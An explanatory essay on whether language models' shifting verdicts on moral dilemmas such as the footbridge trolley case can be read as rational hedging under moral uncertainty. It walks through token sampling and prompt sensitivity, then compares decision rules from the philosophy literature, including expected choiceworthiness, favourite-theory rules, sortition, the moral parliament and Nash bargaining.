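# Changing moral verdicts in language models as hedging under moral uncertainty

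## What hedging between moral theories means, and how a model's answers come to vary

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory or principle is right, not about the facts of a case. Philosophers have proposed rules for choosing under it, and some of those rules leave the choice partly to chance. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also choose each word of a reply partly at random. On a contested moral case, a model may therefore give one verdict, such as "permissible" or "choose option A", in one reply and the opposite verdict in the next. Rewording the question can also change the verdict. Both are forms of verdict variability, and the question is whether either can count as a rational response to moral uncertainty.

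In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large bystander off a bridge into its path, which would stop the trolley and kill the bystander. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, described this situation to o3-mini, an OpenAI model from January 2025, and asked whether to push. Over 100 identical requests, the model answered Yes 71 times and No 29 times. When he named the dilemma instead of describing it, and asked whether pushing is "morally permissible", it answered Yes 53 times and No 47 times. A third wording, taken from an earlier study, produced 2 Yes, 12 No and 86 refusals.

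Answers vary only for some cases and some models. o3-mini answered Yes in all 100 replies when asked about the ordinary trolley problem, where pulling a lever diverts the trolley from five people to one. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered No to the described footbridge case in all 100 replies.

The 71–29 split could be noise from how the software picks words, with no bearing on ethics. It could be error, since 71 replies gave bad advice if pushing is wrong, and 29 did if it is right. Or it could be reasonable, if a careful agent who is unsure which of two moral theories is right should sometimes give one answer and sometimes the other. Deciding between these readings requires working out how an agent should act under moral uncertainty, which is a philosophical question, and knowing where the variation comes from.

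### Moral theories, credence and choiceworthiness

A moral theory ranks the options in a choice from better to worse. Utilitarianism ranks them by the total welfare they produce, so it favours pushing the bystander. Many deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they do more good, forbid it. Someone who knows every fact about the bridge, the trolley and the six people can still be unsure which ranking to follow. If she doubted that a body would stop the trolley, she would be uncertain about the facts instead.

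MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, supply the two measures that most of the literature uses. Credence is a person's degree of belief in a theory, from 0 to 1. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a theory. Some theories only rank options, while others also compare the differences between them, such as by judging one option slightly better than a second and much better than a third, so numbers can represent choiceworthiness in those theories.

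There are good reasons to spread one's credence over several theories. MacAskill and his co-authors point to the difficulty of ethics, to disagreement among people who have thought equally hard, and to overconfidence. People who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, adds that many societies once accepted slavery and infant exposure, which suggests that some present convictions will look just as bad later. The overconfidence figures come from factual questions put to human subjects, so applying them to ethics is an inference, and applying them to language models would be a further one.

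Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty should affect what a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this position externalism. It holds that what someone ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. Weatherson, who defends externalism, argues that an agent who adjusts her conduct to her moral credences cares about rightness as such, when she should care about the things that make acts right, such as other people's welfare. If externalism is correct, one of the two verdicts o3-mini gives is right, the other is wrong, and no degree of moral uncertainty excuses giving both.

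MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good agent can care about both, and they offer a case in which ignoring one's moral doubts looks plainly mistaken. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, but also finds the opposite view plausible. The risotto is better if animal welfare has value, and no worse otherwise. Ordering the foie gras would seem inappropriate even if it turned out that animal welfare has no value. The case gives a fair reason to think that moral uncertainty bears on choice, but because nothing counts against the risotto, it does not settle how to choose when each theory favours a different option.

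### Three meanings of "hedging"

In the philosophical literature, moral hedging means choosing an option by weighing both one's credence in each moral theory and how much is at stake if that theory is true. In a case from MacAskill and his co-authors, a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she survives with a welfare of 50. If Charlotte gets it, she recovers fully, with a welfare of 100. If Susan splits the drug, both survive with a welfare of 49 each. Susan is certain that welfare should be added up, but she has a credence of 0.5 that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and 0.5 that it counts as much as human welfare. Adding up the welfare that counts on each view gives the following scores.

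| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully |
|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug falls only 1 point short of the best option on one view and 2 points short on the other, while giving the whole vial to either patient risks a shortfall of 50. The three philosophers argue that Susan would be morally reckless to do anything but split it. Splitting is a compromise option, meaning one that is not the best on any theory being considered but is nearly the best on all of them.

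Susan's reasoning involves no chance, so with the same credences she would split the drug every time she faced such a pair of patients. Moral hedging in this sense therefore gives no reason for a verdict to vary. It also does not require a compromise option. The footbridge question allowed only Yes or No, and a person hedging there would weigh how badly each answer fares under each theory by how likely that theory is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that a 51% probability of doing something slightly wrong is better than a 49% probability of committing an atrocity.

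Randomizing is a different policy, in which the agent chooses between options by chance, with set probabilities. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) presented language models with pairs of patients competing for a transplant and included a coin flip among the permitted answers. A respondent who picks the coin flip gives a definite verdict, and readers can see that chance will decide and at what odds. The models picked it much less often than human respondents did. By contrast, o3-mini answered the footbridge case with only a Yes or No, so a user who asked once and received a Yes had no sign that the same request produced a No 29 times in 100.

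In everyday speech, hedging means cautious wording. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), one reply from LLaMA 3.1-8B, a small model made by Meta, opens with "There is no one right answer" and sets out a common argument for diverting the trolley. It never makes a choice, yet it rates its confidence at 8. Cautious wording like this doesn't commit the model to any option, and it is compatible with any policy for choosing one.

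The confidence of a model's wording and the stability of its verdicts can also vary independently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, counted words such as "clearly" and "perhaps" in models' explanations of their verdicts on everyday quarrels. Retelling a quarrel in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts, more than any other edit to the story, while the explanations became slightly more confident in tone. The tone was therefore a misleading guide to how stable the verdicts were. It is safer to use separate terms: moral hedging for weighing theories, randomizing for using chance, and stated uncertainty for expressing doubt within a single answer.

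### How one prompt yields different answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts those scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the reply is complete. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, therefore treats it as unsurprising that ChatGPT gives different answers to the same question.

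Suppose that after some prompt the token "Yes" has a probability of 0.71 and "No" has 0.29, and that each request samples one of them independently. A hundred requests would give about 71 Yes answers, and in 95 out of 100 such batches the count would fall between roughly 62 and 80. o3-mini is a reasoning model, so it generates intermediate text, hidden from the user, before it answers. The 71% is then the combined result of many possible chains of reasoning, some of which end in Yes and some in No.

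When a model samples one of several possible answers early in a conversation, that answer can affect everything after it. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) gives a non-moral example from a game of twenty questions with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked whether the hidden object was relatively small, the model answered Yes, but repeating the request with the identical conversation could also produce a No. The justification changed with the answer, from "compact enough to be carried" to "typically too large", and each answer left a different set of possible objects for the rest of the game. A fluent justification is therefore no evidence that the model would give the same verdict again.

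A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and Himmelreich left it at OpenAI's default of 1.0. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which in the urn example would mean Yes every time. Thinking Machines reports that replies from commercial services can still differ at temperature 0. The probabilities behind a service may also shift over time. GPT-4o answered Yes to 30.3% of 1,000 identical trolley requests on 5 March 2026 and to 14% of 100 nine days later, although the model version was the same. Himmelreich suspects a change in the software around the model, such as its safety filters.

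The same procedure picks the next word in a recipe, a game or a moral verdict, so variation in verdicts is not by itself a sign of moral deliberation. A 0.71 probability of printing "Yes" is also not the same as a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.71 that pushing is right. The model's output probabilities come from training on text and human feedback, and they may well reflect real disagreement in that material. Evidence is needed to establish whether they also track anything that deserves to be called credence.

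Rewording a prompt changes the probabilities from which the model's answer is drawn, because the model computes them from the prompt. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that two descriptions of one case will receive the same probabilities. The gap between Himmelreich's 71 and 53 Yes answers is unlikely to be luck, since two batches of 100 drawn with the same probabilities would differ by that much less than one time in a hundred. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured variation from both repetition and rewording. When they ran identical prompts three times, the four models they tested failed to repeat their verdict on between 4% and 13% of the quarrels, depending on the model. Changing the narrator's point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts.

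The two kinds of variation need different defences. An agent who randomizes on purpose might give different answers to the same question while keeping the odds of each answer fixed. Rewording the question gives such an agent no reason to change those odds if the theories, the credences and the stakes stay the same.

Some rewordings do change the question, however. A person can consistently think that pushing is permissible without thinking that she should push. The reverse is harder to defend, since anything one ought to do must be permissible. Yet o3-mini endorsed pushing more often when asked whether to do it than when asked whether it was permissible. Himmelreich's two prompts also differed in whether they described the dilemma or only named it, so we cannot tell from the counts which change was responsible.

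### A two-theory example

We can compare the rules for moral uncertainty using a small example. An agent divides her credence between two moral theories and must choose between options A and B, with no compromise available.

| | Credence | Choiceworthiness of A | Choiceworthiness of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 30 |

Theory 1 is more probable and favours A by 10 points, while Theory 2 is less probable and favours B by 30. Whichever option the agent takes, one theory ranks it last, so she has no equivalent of splitting the drug.

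The table assumes that a point on Theory 1 counts as much as a point on Theory 2. Multiplying all of Theory 2's scores by ten would not change how it ranks A and B, but it would make the difference between them look ten times larger next to Theory 1's. Philosophers call the difficulty of comparing scores across theories the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. In the trolley problem, the question is whether four additional deaths are worse under utilitarianism than breaking an absolute rule against killing is under deontology. Some philosophers think such questions have no answer.

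Given the numbers, some rules select a single option, for instance by comparing the options' expected choiceworthiness. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the average of its scores, weighted by the credence in each theory. Other rules use a lottery to choose between A and B.

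## Theory: rules that give one answer

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The rule that most of the literature treats as the default tells an agent to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. Written out for option A, this credence-weighted average (EC) is:

EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

C(T₁) is the agent's credence in the first theory, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. In the two-theory example, A scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, and B scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 30 = 12. The rule selects B, although she thinks A is more likely to be better. As long as her credences and the choiceworthiness values stay the same, the rule selects B every time.

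MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where weighting values by their probabilities is the standard method. One objection is that moral truths could not have been otherwise, so it makes no sense to assign them probabilities. The philosophers reply that the same is true of mathematical truths, yet someone who hasn't worked out the 1,000th decimal digit of pi should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7.

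They also describe a woman, Sophie, who is sure that she ought not to eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience, which is a factual matter, or about which experiences make something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, it could be very important for her to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken. That seems absurd, which is a good reason to use one method for both, at least where the theories supply numbers that an agent can average.

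### Following a favourite theory or a favourite option

Two simpler rules do not depend on how much is at stake. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent should do what her most credible theory permits. Under My Favourite Option, she should choose the option most likely to be permissible, counting her credence in every theory that permits it. Both rules select A every time in the example, because the only theory that favours A has a credence of 0.6.

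Both rules would still select A if B's score on Theory 2 rose from 30 to 30,000. They would also forbid Susan, the doctor with two dying patients, from splitting the drug, because splitting is not the best option on either view she takes seriously. MacAskill and his co-authors consider this insensitivity to stakes a serious problem.

My Favourite Theory's verdict also depends on how an agent divides up theories. Suppose she realizes that Theory 1 is two slightly different theories, each with a credence of 0.3, and that both favour A. Theory 2, at 0.4, is now her favourite, so the rule switches to B, even though her credence that A is the better option is still 0.6. A rewording that merely reminded her of the distinction could therefore reverse her verdict. My Favourite Option avoids this because it picks the option she thinks is most likely to be right, which is still A.

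Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in a 2014 article, proposed counting two theories as versions of one theory only if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues object that this divides her credence into very small shares. They imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She is unsure how much more they matter, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions of prioritarianism with 1% each. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and she must follow it even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism oppose it.

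According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, My Favourite Option's verdict depends on how the agent divides up her options, and the rule can favour A over B, B over C, and C over A. An agent who followed such a cycle might give different answers depending on which pair of options she was offered. That would be a defect in the rule, since the cycle can lead her through a series of choices that is certain to be worse than an available alternative.

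### Why randomizing cannot raise the score

Suppose the agent in the two-theory example lets chance decide, taking A with probability q and B otherwise. The expected choiceworthiness of this lottery is 6q + 12(1 − q) = 12 − 6q. It is highest when q = 0, so that she always takes B. If she matches the probabilities to her credences, taking A with probability 0.6, the expected choiceworthiness is 8.4. That is better than always taking A but 3.6 points worse than always taking B.

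The same holds for any number of theories and options. A lottery's score is a weighted average of its options' scores, so it can't be higher than the best option's score. It can equal that score only if the lottery gives no chance to lower-scoring options. Someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness therefore never has a reason to prefer a lottery to the best option.

This assumes that, on each theory, a lottery's value comes only from the options it might produce. On some theories, the lottery may have value in itself, for instance because a coin flip treats two transplant patients fairly. Flipping a coin is then a third option with its own score, and the agent should choose it if that score is above 12. She would then answer "flip a coin" every time, rather than "A" to one person and "B" to the next.

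Risk aversion can strengthen the case against randomizing. MacAskill and colleagues leave open how cautious an agent should be, and hold only that she should be equally cautious about moral and factual uncertainty. They cite Lara Buchak's theory, in which a cautious agent gives the chance of a better result less weight than its probability. In one simple version, the weight is the square of the probability of doing at least that well. A then scores 0.6² × 10 = 3.6, and B scores 0.4² × 30 = 4.8. A fair coin flip between them has a 0.5 chance of yielding at least 10 points and a 0.2 chance of yielding a further 20, so it scores 0.5² × 10 + 0.2² × 20 = 3.3, which is lower than either option.

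A different kind of caution does favour a lottery. Before the draw, an agent could calculate each lottery's expected value on each theory and choose the lottery whose lowest expected value is highest. Taking A with a probability of 0.75 is worth 7.5 on both theories, while either option alone is worth 0 on one of them. But this agent no longer averages across theories according to her credences, and her reasoning is closer to a compromise between the theories, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

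### Ties and near-ties

Two options can have the same expected choiceworthiness. In the example, this happens when the agent's credence in Theory 1 is 0.75, because A then scores 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and B scores 0.25 × 30 = 7.5. Every lottery between them also scores 7.5. MacAskill and colleagues allow more than one option to be appropriate, so the agent may take A, take B or flip a coin. The rule doesn't recommend flipping over taking A every time.

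My Favourite Theory produces a tie when two theories share the highest credence. Choosing one of them at random seems arbitrary to MacAskill and his co-authors. Allowing whatever either theory permits is worse, because a man split evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view could then sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman prevent this by forbidding an agent to follow whichever tied theory he violated most recently. The man then can't alternate between the two views, and once he has acted on the pro-life view, he has to stay with it. A chatbot that answers each request afresh has no record of which theory it last violated, so it could comply only by settling the tie the same way every time.

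Exact ties occur only when credences and scores line up precisely, but near-ties occur more easily. If the agent's credence in Theory 1 is 0.74, A scores 7.4 and B scores 7.8. If it is 0.76, A scores 7.6 and B scores 7.2. A change of 0.02 in credence reverses the verdict, so someone who read a good argument for Theory 1 between two conversations could reasonably say B in the first and A in the second.

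Resampling doesn't give the model a new argument. The prompt and training are the same each time, so the model's credences, if it has any, should be the same in every reply. At 0.74, the answer should always be B. A reasoning model might reach a credence of 0.74 in one chain of intermediate text and 0.76 in another, and apply the rule correctly both times. The conflicting verdicts would then come from unstable credences, and moral uncertainty gives no reason for credences to change while the evidence stays the same.

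When two options nearly tie, however, varying between them loses little expected choiceworthiness. At a credence of 0.74, flipping a fair coin scores 7.6, only 0.2 points less than taking B. At the original credence of 0.6, the same coin flip would score 3 points less than the better option. If the footbridge dilemma is a near-tie for o3-mini, its 71–29 split is a minor fault by the standard of expected choiceworthiness. We can't tell from the counts alone whether the dilemma is a near-tie, because a model might also split its answers when one option is much better by that standard.

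Under the favourite rules, acting on small changes in credence can be damaging. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) withdrew his support for the rule because of a case in which an agent finds two theories equally credible. She knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them, say to 0.6, but she doesn't know which one. She will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold option, worth 5 on the theory that the argument supports and 1 on the other. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the bold option whichever theory the argument supports.

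If Theory 1 is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the argument will support it, so always choosing boldly is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same is true for Theory 2. Always playing safe is worth 4 on both theories. So by both theories' standards, an agent who sides with whichever theory is slightly ahead does worse than one who ignores the argument and plays safe. My Favourite Option has the same result. If a point on one theory is worth a point on the other, expected choiceworthiness avoids this result because it selects the safe option in both situations.

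### The problem of comparing theories

The most common objection to maximizing expected choiceworthiness is that it depends on that proviso. With credences of 0.6 in Theory 1 and 0.4 in Theory 2, B beats A only if B scores above 15 on Theory 2, so whoever chooses the scale for Theory 2's scores can determine which option wins.

Gustafsson compares the problem to exchange rates between currencies. He argues that having some credence in two theories does not commit anyone to a rate between them. His example is total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average. If one unit of total well-being counts the same as one unit of average well-being, the average view would have almost no influence on most decisions, because in a population of billions an act that adds a unit to the total barely changes the average. He thinks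 any other rate would look arbitrary.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. The "common ground" approach looks for something that both theories value. If one theory values only welfare and another values welfare and beauty, it is natural to count a unit of welfare equally on both. Tarsney defends the related view that comparisons must come from the theories' own content. This is persuasive for theories that overlap neatly, but it offers no obvious way to compare utilitarianism with Kant's ethics, which sorts acts into those that satisfy a moral law and those that violate it. Other philosophers propose that all moral theories place options on a single scale of choiceworthiness, though critics doubt that rival theories share one.

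A third approach rescales the theories so that each has influence in proportion to its credence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart suggested treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal on every theory. In the two-theory example, A then scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, so the verdict changes to A. Gustafsson shows that this method also selects the bold option in his case, so it has the same fault as My Favourite Theory. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead equalize the variance, or spread, of each theory's scores over all possible options. There are infinitely many possible options, so this method requires deciding how much each one counts, and it isn't clear that any way of doing so is principled.

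The disagreement over exchange rates can therefore change the verdict from B to A. But each proposed rate gives a single verdict, and a person who is unsure about the rate gains nothing by alternating between the verdicts that different rates give. If no rate exists, expected choiceworthiness can't rank A and B, but My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule would still select A. The Borda rule, a voting method that MacAskill adapted for theories that only rank options, scores an option by how many alternatives it beats and how many beat it.

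An agent who rejects those rules too might conclude that neither option is more appropriate. She could then choose either one, and might give different answers on different days without breaking any rule. This does not show that her uncertainty gives her a reason to vary her answers.

### Small credences and enormous stakes

Under expected choiceworthiness, a very improbable theory can also determine which option is best. Suppose the agent moves a little of her credence from Theory 1 to a Theory 3, on which A is worth 10,000 points and B is worth nothing. A scores higher than B once her credence in Theory 3 exceeds about 0.0006. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any probability, however small, can outweigh a certain good if enough is at stake.

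Some apparent cases of fanaticism are milder than they look, because a small credence in a demanding moral view doesn't automatically decide what someone should do. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries who fail to give much of their income to the very poor act as wrongly as someone who walks past a drowning child. A reader who doubts this might still seem bound to give, in case Singer is right. MacAskill and colleagues answer that she also has to consider the chance that spending the money on herself is better. In a calculation they describe as very rough, using an estimated cost of $3,200 to save a child's life, they suggest that she should give if her credence in Singer's conclusion is at least 10%, but perhaps need not if it is below 1%.

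This answer works less well against theories that set no limit on how much can be at stake. An agent could ignore theories below some minimum credence, but any cut-off seems arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. She could also cap choiceworthiness, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a cap is hard to justify in ethics, since saving one person's life does not seem to matter less when others have already been saved.

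Whether she accepts fanaticism, uses a cut-off or imposes a limit, she gets the same verdict every time from the same credences, but her choice affects how sensitive the verdict is to changes in those credences. Where a credence of 0.0006 can reverse the verdict, a model would need very stable credences in very unlikely theories to keep giving the same answer, and a passing mention of such a theory in the prompt might change its answer.

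The rule can permit randomizing when stakes are infinite. If Theory 3 gave A infinite choiceworthiness, A's expected choiceworthiness would be infinite, and so would that of any lottery with some chance of producing A. The rule would then permit even a lottery that produces B 999,999 times in a million and A otherwise. This is hard to accept as advice for someone who thinks A might be infinitely important, so it is a better reason to keep infinite values out of the formula than to give random answers.

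### Arguments that the whole approach fails

*Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen, 2015) presents a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. Nissan-Rozen suggests that these rules fail because they wrongly assume that moral value can be meaningfully compared between theories.

MacAskill and colleagues take him to argue that nobody can plausibly take account of both moral and factual uncertainty. The argument depends on a principle he calls Standard Dominance. They reply that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously, and is unsure how averse to risk morality requires her to be, should not find this principle plausible, so the argument "has no bite". Their reply is a single footnote, and a reader who is more confident of the principle than of moral hedging could draw the opposite conclusion.

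If Nissan-Rozen is right, the agent loses her justification for choosing B in the two-theory example. This doesn't justify alternating between A and B, because he objects to comparing the theories, not to giving one answer. Three years earlier, he had published a justification for using lotteries, but that is a separate argument, and the counterexample can't establish its conclusion.

Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on what he considers reasonable and extremely minimal definitions of a moral theory. Defenders of the rule already accept a limited version of this claim. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, recommend the rule only when the differences between options have sizes under every theory considered and those sizes can be compared across theories. The table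 in the two-theory example meets both conditions by assumption. This restriction may not answer Côté's objection, because he claims that his result requires very little of a moral theory.

Côté also concludes that any theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. This includes My Favourite Theory and rules that use lotteries or model the decision on a parliament of moral theories. Someone who defends varying verdicts therefore can't use his argument against expected choiceworthiness without it also applying to her own rule. She could accept some pathological results in order to have a rule, or she could adopt externalism and deny that her moral credences bear on the choice at all.

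An agent may also be unsure which rule to follow. In the two-theory example, expected choiceworthiness selects B and My Favourite Theory selects A. If she needs a further rule to choose between them, she may be unsure about that rule too, and so on without end. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the search for rational principles of moral uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a more hopeful result by Philip Trammell, who shows that, under moderately strong assumptions, the competing rules rank the options the same way after enough steps. The agent could then be certain which option is best while still unsure which rule is correct. A model that had learned from defenders of both rules might apply one in one reply and the other in the next. This would explain why its verdicts varied, but following either rule consistently would not produce the mixture.

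## Theory: rules that give each answer a chance

### Drawing a theory at random

An agent can also give mixed verdicts by consistently following one rule, if that rule includes a lottery. In the simplest such rule, the sortition model, the agent picks a moral theory at random, with probability equal to her credence in it, and does what it recommends. In the two-theory example, she takes A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

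The model avoids several problems that other rules have. The agent needs no exchange rate between the theories' scores. Dividing Theory 1 into two versions with a credence of 0.3 each changes nothing, because A's chance is still 0.6. A very improbable theory seldom decides what the agent does, even if its stakes are enormous, because it is seldom drawn.

She still has to decide how often to draw. If she draws again only when her credences change, she will give the same verdict until she meets a new argument. To vary her answers to the same question, as o3-mini did, she would have to draw again each time someone asked it.

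The main objection comes from a guessing game. A jar holds 40 red balls, 20 white, 20 green, 10 blue and 10 yellow, and a player must name the colour of a ball before drawing it. If she always says red, she is right 40% of the time. If she says red 40% of the time, white 20% of the time and so on, she is right only 26% of the time, because 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.26. This second strategy, called probability matching, does worse because every guess other than red is less likely to be right.

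The same arithmetic applies to moral theories. An agent who matches her verdicts to credences of 0.6 and 0.4 picks the better option with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, whereas always taking A gives her 0.6. Wrong guesses about a jar are all equally bad, while some moral mistakes are far worse than others. This difference doesn't help the sortition model, however, because it ignores stakes too. In the example, its lottery had an expected choiceworthiness of 8.4, against 12 for B. The model is therefore less likely to be right than My Favourite Option, and worse at avoiding serious mistakes than maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

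The idea that a theory's influence should be proportional to its credence remains attractive. Other proposals try to keep that idea while allowing compromise between theories.

### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched one such proposal in a January 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* He asks the agent to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what the parliament decides. His example is someone with 90% credence in egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, and 10% in total utilitarianism. She might donate part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other issues to win on that one.

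Under ordinary majority voting, a bloc with more than half the seats would win every vote and have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore supposes that the delegates believe a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, which avoids "paying the cost of the randomization".

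Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, develop Bostrom's sketch and call the lottery rule proportional chances voting. Before voting, delegates can propose new options, agree to support a compromise, or trade votes on one motion for votes on another. Because even a small minority can change the odds, every bloc has a reason to bargain with every other. If the lottery really decided, an option that nearly everyone opposed could win by luck. Newberry and Ord avoid this as Bostrom does: the delegates believe the lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, the theory can stipulate that they never notice the deception.

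The final verdict therefore involves no chance. In the two-theory example, 60 delegates vote for A and 40 for B. With no compromise available, neither bloc can offer the other anything better than the lottery they expect, so A wins every time. Because that lottery is never held, the moral parliament does not support a model that answers Yes in some replies and No in others.

Newberry and Ord use a case called Kira's Dinner to show how the bargaining might go. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence between four views, three of which are forms of utilitarianism. On Human Welfare, only human welfare matters. On Vertebrate Welfare, pigs matter too but clams hardly do. On Animal Welfare, all animals matter. The fourth view, No Pork, forbids eating pork under any circumstances.

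| View | Kira's credence | Dishes the view permits |
|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | Pie only |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | Linguine only |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | Curry only |
| No Pork | 20% | Linguine or curry |

My Favourite Theory selects the pie, because Human Welfare has the highest credence. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, as would expected choiceworthiness. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pie and the ten from Animal Welfare strongly oppose the linguine, but nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the case leaves out too much for a formal verdict.

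Counting the votes without deals shows how much the answer depends on the bargaining. Human Welfare's 40 delegates vote for the pie, Vertebrate Welfare's 30 for the linguine and Animal Welfare's 10 for the curry. No Pork's 20 delegates find both dishes without pork acceptable. If all 20 choose the curry, the pie wins with 40 votes to 30 for each of the other dishes, although 60 delegates consider the pie seriously wrong.

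In a real election, those 60 would try to unite behind one dish. Delegates who expect a lottery have less reason to unite, since a vote for either dish reduces the pie's chance by the same amount. If Human Welfare's delegates all vote for the pie, the curry needs at least 11 votes from Vertebrate Welfare to win, and Vertebrate Welfare's delegates slightly prefer the linguine. Animal Welfare would have to offer them something in return, such as votes on another motion.

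The theory doesn't specify which deals the delegates would strike. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the model lacks a full account of which tactics, such as blackmail, to forbid, and a rule for setting the agenda. An agent who imagined the negotiations afresh each time might therefore reach the curry one time and the pie another. Her verdicts would vary because the procedure is incomplete, and a more exact version of the parliament would remove the variation.

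### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the bargaining exact by leaving out the vote. They borrow a standard solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining between people, and they treat moral theories as the bargainers. The agent chooses the option or lottery with the highest value of N:

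N(x) = (CW₁(x) − d₁)^C(T₁) × (CW₂(x) − d₂)^C(T₂)

Here CW₁(x) is the score of option x on Theory 1, or the average score if x is a lottery. The fallback point, d₁ and d₂, is each theory's score if the bargaining fails. The formula raises each theory's gain over the fallback to the power of the agent's credence in that theory, so the gains of a more credible theory have more influence on the result.

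Suppose that the fallback is the worst available result on each theory, which is 0 for both theories in the two-theory example. If the agent takes A with probability q, her average score is 10q on Theory 1 and 30(1 − q) on Theory 2, so:

N(q) = (10q)^0.6 × (30(1 − q))^0.4

Always taking A or always taking B makes one of the two factors zero, so N is 0. A fair coin flip gives about 7.76. Setting the slope of log N to zero gives 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so N is highest at q = 0.6, where it is about 7.92. At these odds, Theory 1 gets an average of 6 points out of a possible 10 and Theory 2 gets 12 out of a possible 30, so each theory receives a share of its possible gain equal to the agent's credence in it.

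Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1 generalizes this result. Whenever two theories rank two options in opposite orders, and the fallback is each theory's worst result, the Nash bargaining solution is a lottery with odds equal to the credences. The sortition model gives the same odds, but here they come from a bargain between the theories. Nash bargaining also ranks the lottery above either option, whereas expected choiceworthiness merely permits a coin flip when the options tie.

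This is an argument for varying a verdict on a question with only two answers, such as whether to push the bystander off the footbridge. An agent with a credence of 0.71 in a theory that favours pushing, and 0.29 in one that forbids it, would answer Yes with probability 0.71. o3-mini's 71 Yes answers would fit this policy if its credence in the first theory were also 0.71, but counting its answers can't establish its credence.

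The rule ignores how much is at stake in a choice between two options. Raising B's score on Theory 2 from 30 to 30,000 multiplies N by the same number for every lottery, so the agent still takes A with probability 0.6, even if A is an atrocity according to Theory 2 and only a minor improvement according to Theory 1. Anyone who objects to My Favourite Theory because it ignores stakes should find this rule only slightly better.

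The odds also depend on the fallback. If the fallback is to do nothing, which scores −10 on Theory 1 and 0 on Theory 2, A's chance drops from 0.6 to 0.2, because Theory 1 has more to lose if negotiation fails, which weakens its bargaining position. If doing nothing scores −15 or less on Theory 1, the rule always selects B.

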